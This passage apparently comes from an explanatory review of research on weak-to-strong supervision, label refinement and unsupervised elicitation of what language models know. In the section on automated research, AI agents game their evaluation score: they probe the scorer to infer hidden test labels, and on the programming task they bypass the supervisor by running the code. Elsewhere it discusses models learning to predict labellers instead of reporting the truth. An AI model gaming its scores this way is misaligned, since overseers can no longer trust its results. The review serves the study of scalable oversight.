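Unfamiliar data can remove the benefit. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors that rely on a misleading cue, such as a pasture behind a cow. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if atypical items,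 such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the student's and the supervisor's training data; otherwise it may fail to improve however many labels it gets.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

Imitation is a practical form of a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. The problem is how to make a model report what it knows when it may know more than the people training it. A model trained on human labels could learn to say whether an answer is right, or it could learn to predict what a person would say, a strategy known as the human simulator.

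Telling the truth and predicting the annotators both fit every correct label. Suppose a model knows that 1/2 equals 0.5, and also knows that the annotators reject correct fractions because their key is in decimals. The two strategies give the same verdict on decimal answers but differ on fractions, where the labels reward predicting the annotators. This is the same circularity as in choosing between judges by their agreement with the labels, except that the choice happens inside one model during training.

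Removing the fractions from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because both strategies then fit all the labels. How the model later handles fractions depends on which strategy was easier for it to learn. Training only on easy items with reliable labels, known as easy-to-hard generalisation, leaves open which strategy the model will learn. It may also fail simply because the gains don't extend to the hardest items. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than without that training.

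Burns and colleagues warn that their main experiments probably make the problem look too easy. Language models learn from human writing, so future ones may predict people's mistakes far better than a large model predicts a small one's. To test an extreme case, they added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to each question, which made imitation trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

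Another of their tests had a more encouraging result. They used correct labels to train a linear classifier to read the right answer from a large model's activations, and it was right 72% of the time. After the large model had trained on flawed labels, a new classifier of the same kind was right 78% of the time, while fully training the model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, although the researchers still needed correct labels to find it.

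### Replacing doubtful labels

A developer can also use the student to improve the labels before training again. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, did this with written answers as the labels. They split the dataset in half and trained one model on each half. Each model then wrote new answers for the half it had not seen, so that it could not repeat memorised answers. A fallible reviewer, either a small model or a person in a hurry, compared each new answer with the old one. The new answer replaced the old one if the reviewer preferred it, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh model then trained on the revised dataset.

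The usual alternative is to train the model further on the reviewer's comparisons, so that it produces the kind of answer the reviewer prefers. Ye and colleagues used a common method for this, direct preference optimisation, and found that it hardly helped when the reviewer was unreliable. The model learned the reviewer's mistakes if they let it change a lot, and could not unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the original answers if they held it close to its starting point. Label refinement did better in all four simulated settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions, with students of up to 70 billion parameters.

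The reviewer is essential. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of answers without any comparisons, performance fell. They write that the labels improve as long as the reviewer picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on the proposals. Consider only the items where exactly one of the two answers is right. If the new answer is right in a share r of these cases, then 1 − r of the old answers are right. If the reviewer chooses correctly in a share c of them, then after the review c of the answers are right (ignoring the limit on replacements). The labels therefore improve only if

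c > 1 − r.

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.7, the share of right answers rises from 40% to 70%. With r = 0.2, a reviewer who chooses correctly 70% of the time makes the labels worse. An average value of c can also hide a systematic error. A reviewer who believes that fractions are wrong keeps the labels that reject them, and discards a correct label if the model proposes a wrong one.

In one test, paid workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions, and later 30 to 60 seconds to compare each answer with a model's. One worker had described a "random forest" as an unmapped wood, and a reviewer replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In both rounds, reviewers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the instructions. Label refinement again did better than preference optimisation, but this result relies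 on grades from GPT-4o, another automated judge.

*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the supervisor's labels instead of replacing them. It uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activations, which of the supervisor's other labels are reliable. The student learns only from those. If the small set contained the same systematic error as the supervisor's labels, the network would learn to classify labels with that error as reliable.

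### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that giving the most weight to the most accurate of several supervisors can be a mistake, even when each one's accuracy is known. A student inherits only the errors it can represent, so a supervisor with large errors that the student can't reproduce may be a better teacher than one with small errors that it can. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The proofs cover students that learn by a linear rule, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, but not the full training of a language model.

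Unlabelled data can't show which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two cases that have identical supervisor and student predictions and differ only in the unseen truth. In one, the student's squared error is one unit higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is three units lower. Errors that every judge shares pose a similar problem, but in Li and Cai's model a few correct labels are enough to choose the weights.

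Jeon and colleagues let the student learn during training how much weight to give each supervisor. In most cases their method gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor. But it starts by training the student on the items where all the supervisors agree, including any that they all get wrong in the same way.

### Automated research on the problem

By 2026, AI agents were researching weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods, scored by how much of the performance gap they recovered. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat response people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days,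 for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, closely resembles the Dawid–Skene model. It differs in that it lets the supervisor's error rates vary from item to item and starts from the strong model's own predictions.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried the Dawid–Skene-like method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's opinions well enough. So the 97% shows how quickly agents can improve a measurable score, but not that the problem is solved for the models people use.

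The agents also exploited the score. They had no access to the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked. An agent could work out the correct label for an item by changing its prediction for that item and checking whether the score rose. Some agents did this for the items they were least sure about. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, ignoring both the supervisor and the student. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and they recommend testing any method the agents find on new datasets, which again requires correct labels.

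### Labels that fit together

If a strong model already knows the answers, a developer might do without labels entirely and look for a set of answers that is consistent. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and other colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with a model's activations. It turns each claim into two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a small classifier, or probe, to give each version a probability of being true. Calling these p⁺ and p⁻, it minimises

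(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second term discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. A probe that detects the truth gets a perfect score of zero, but so does one that detects whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim, since the character can't agree with both versions. As with the Dawid–Skene model, the formula doesn't show which of the two groups of answers is the true one.

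Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement, that a language model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given the rest) − (number of contradictions),

where α is a fixed weight. It starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true. (A careless version of this rule would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.)

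The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and measured their accuracy on new items.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting false answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
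| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

For Alpaca, each reference label for training is one person's opinion, while the test uses the majority view of four people. On this task, the model's own labels beat the human ones. On the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so a judge calibrated on their verdicts would have learned from very poor labels.

Random errors in labels may not always cancel out. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the model's own but had its errors placed at random. Models given these labels as examples in a prompt did substantially worse than models given the model's own labels. A prompt holds at most a few hundred examples, which may be too few for random errors to cancel out. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels, including the wrong ones, also match its understanding of the task better.

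Consistency does not help if nothing leads the model to the intended standard. In another test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because many other standards for a good poem are just as consistent. A labelling convention that always rejects fractions is also consistent, and a model that had learned it could predict each label made under it from the others.

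### When something is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what such methods find when the data contain another prominent feature. They used several methods, including contrast-consistent search, which is related to Wen and colleagues' method but needs less compute. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the added feature was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense, so the damage seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model.

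They also used public statements by politicians and others, labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, all but one method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception averaged many different probes. In a similar test on news comments, most methods meant to detect sexually explicit content detected toxicity at least as well.

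The methods also performed poorly when errors were rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. A random ranking would put a malicious sequence above a safe one 50% of the time, and no method that learned from the unbalanced data did so more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on correct labels for a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining that kind of supervision with the label-free methods helped only sometimes.

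The methods were also overconfident about questions with no correct answer. On a mix of mathematics solutions and political opinions, all of them were about as sure of their verdicts on the opinions as on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues found these failures because they had labels for every dataset. A developer who used the same methods to look for harmful behaviour that people can't recognise would have no such labels, and could mistake a detector of political leaning or agreement for a detector of truth.
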